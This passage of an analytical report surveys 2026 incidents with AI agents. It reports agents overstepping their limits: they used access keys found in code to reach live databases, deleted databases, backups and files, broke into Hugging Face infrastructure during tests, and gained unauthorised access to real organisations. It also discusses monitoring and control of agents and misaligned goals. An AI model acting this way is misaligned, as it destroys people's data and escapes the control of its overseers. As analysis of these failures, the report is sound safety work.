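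METR found that none of these agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if somebody had applied it. This is encouraging, and OpenAI's account of July supports the finding. But the finding is partly circular, because an agent that escaped all monitoring and left no evidence would be very unlikely to appear on a list of known incidents. METR also warns that companies may have missed much worse cases or not reported them.

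The list also can't show how often a kind of failure happens, only that it does. It leaves out most of the cheating METR detected, and nobody knows how many agent runs the public cases came from.

### Deleted databases

Most failures in ordinary use that reach the news involve an agent deleting something. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus, was doing a routine job for the start-up PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent came across an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and the backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), apparently about the same case, reports that the agent then apologised.

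The company wanted to keep its data, but keeping it wasn't part of the agent's task. No one could have noticed the problem and intervened within nine seconds, so the feedback had to come before the deletion, for example as a request for approval. Like the cost-cutter, the agent used whatever access it could find, but nothing suggests that it was over-optimising a proxy. The simpler explanation is that the company had left a powerful key where a program could find it, and that the agent could also reach the backups.

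Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for the test version and destroyed it. The agent had unrestricted rights, and backups saved only part of the data. It told the developer what had happened and that it was to blame, so the failure was not silent. The case most resembles what Arjmandi calls a binding error, in which an agent follows the right plan on the wrong object. People make this mistake too, which is why many firms don't let the same login change both live and test databases.

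In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its headline. A junction is a link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another one, so a program that empties it carelessly can delete files elsewhere. This is an engineering mistake that a short clean-up script could also make.

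The case of a Greek photographer known as Tassos M is harder to classify. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reports that he asked an agent to sort through his files and it deleted them all. The agent may have treated an empty folder as a sorted one, in which case its objective left out the need to keep the files. It may equally have got a command wrong. Tassos accepted part of the blame for trusting the agent so much.

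None of these reports is good evidence of drift. A missing database is easy to notice, but to show that an agent drifted, somebody has to compare its behaviour early in the run with its behaviour later on. OpenAI's agents left records that made this possible. A freelancer whose hard drive was wiped by an agent usually has no such records, so some apparent accidents may well be cases of drift.

### "Going rogue"

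Newspapers often describe these events as AI "going rogue". Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that this description treats the agents' autonomy as the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. The agents had a lot of freedom in how to pursue their task, which he and Passi called "delegated discretion" in an earlier report, but OpenAI decided how much freedom to give them and was responsible for enforcing the limits.

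The timeline supports him. OpenAI set impossible tasks, connected isolated agents to a shared server, ran the test without its monitors and carried on after the alert in June. Singh compares the decision to restart with the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where, according to the sociologist Diane Vaughan, each decision that a problem was manageable became a reason to accept the next problem. He wants a safety team that sees the findings of both researchers and security staff and can stop a test from restarting. In *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, Goncalves De Oliviera is also sceptical of the "rogue" story.

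Other critics worry about the opposite error, securing the environment while neglecting the model's goals. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the attack, but objects that suppressing the symptoms of a model's bad goals is different from improving the goals. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls concentrating only on securing the test environment a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months.

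In an OpenAI experiment, giving a model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses reduced its tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of up to 100 or more. This strongly supports Singh's emphasis on conditions. But a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the rest then used.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because OpenAI both trained the model and ran the test, so it is responsible whether the main fault was in the model or in the conditions. The distinction matters more for a firm that buys its agent from someone else. If the cost-cutting agent deletes the backups, the developer will blame the firm's careless permissions and the firm will blame the model, and both may be right.

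In two other cases, the failures depended heavily on how the tests were set up. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that three of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests. A UK government institute had a similar problem with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access but hadn't explicitly told them what they must not do there. The missing prohibitions are a simple example of a left-out attribute. Corrective feedback worked much better than at OpenAI, because the institute ended its tests soon after it detected the activity and cut off access to the models later the same day.

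### What gets counted

Incident lists contain only failures that somebody noticed, and some kinds are much easier to notice than others. Suppose agents cause 100 loud failures, such as deleted databases, and 100 silent ones, such as wrong figures in a report. If people notice 90 of the loud failures and 5 of the silent ones, silent failures will make up about 5% of the list but half of the total. Seeing few silent failures in the news therefore does not show that they are rare.

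Incident lists can also record a description of an event before anyone understands it. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents, with an AI-written summary dated 20 July. It attributes the breach to "an autonomous AI agent" and doesn't name a developer, because OpenAI didn't reveal its part until the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company itself first saw the attack mainly as a security problem and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

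Surveys of companies vary too much in their results to be useful, although they could include failures that never became public. *Two Thirds of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Khumalo, 2026) describes a survey for the security company Cequence in which 65% of 202 technology and security leaders said their agents had acted outside their intended scope. Rubrik, another security company, supported a survey of more than 800 people in which the figure for "a disruptive agent-related incident" was 98%, according to a press release carried by AAP (2026). A third figure comes from the headline of Cawley (2026), *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*.

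Chance doesn't explain these differences, because the margin of error on 65% would be about 7 percentage points for a random sample of 202 people. The surveys asked different people about different things, and an "incident" could be anything from a chatbot opening the wrong file to the loss of a customer database. Cequence and Rubrik also sell protection against the problem they were measuring. The most informative figure is probably the 29% in the Cequence survey who said the out-of-scope behaviour had caused measurable harm, though even that depends on what each firm measured.

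The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, neither of which the team at OpenAI could do with the research model in August.
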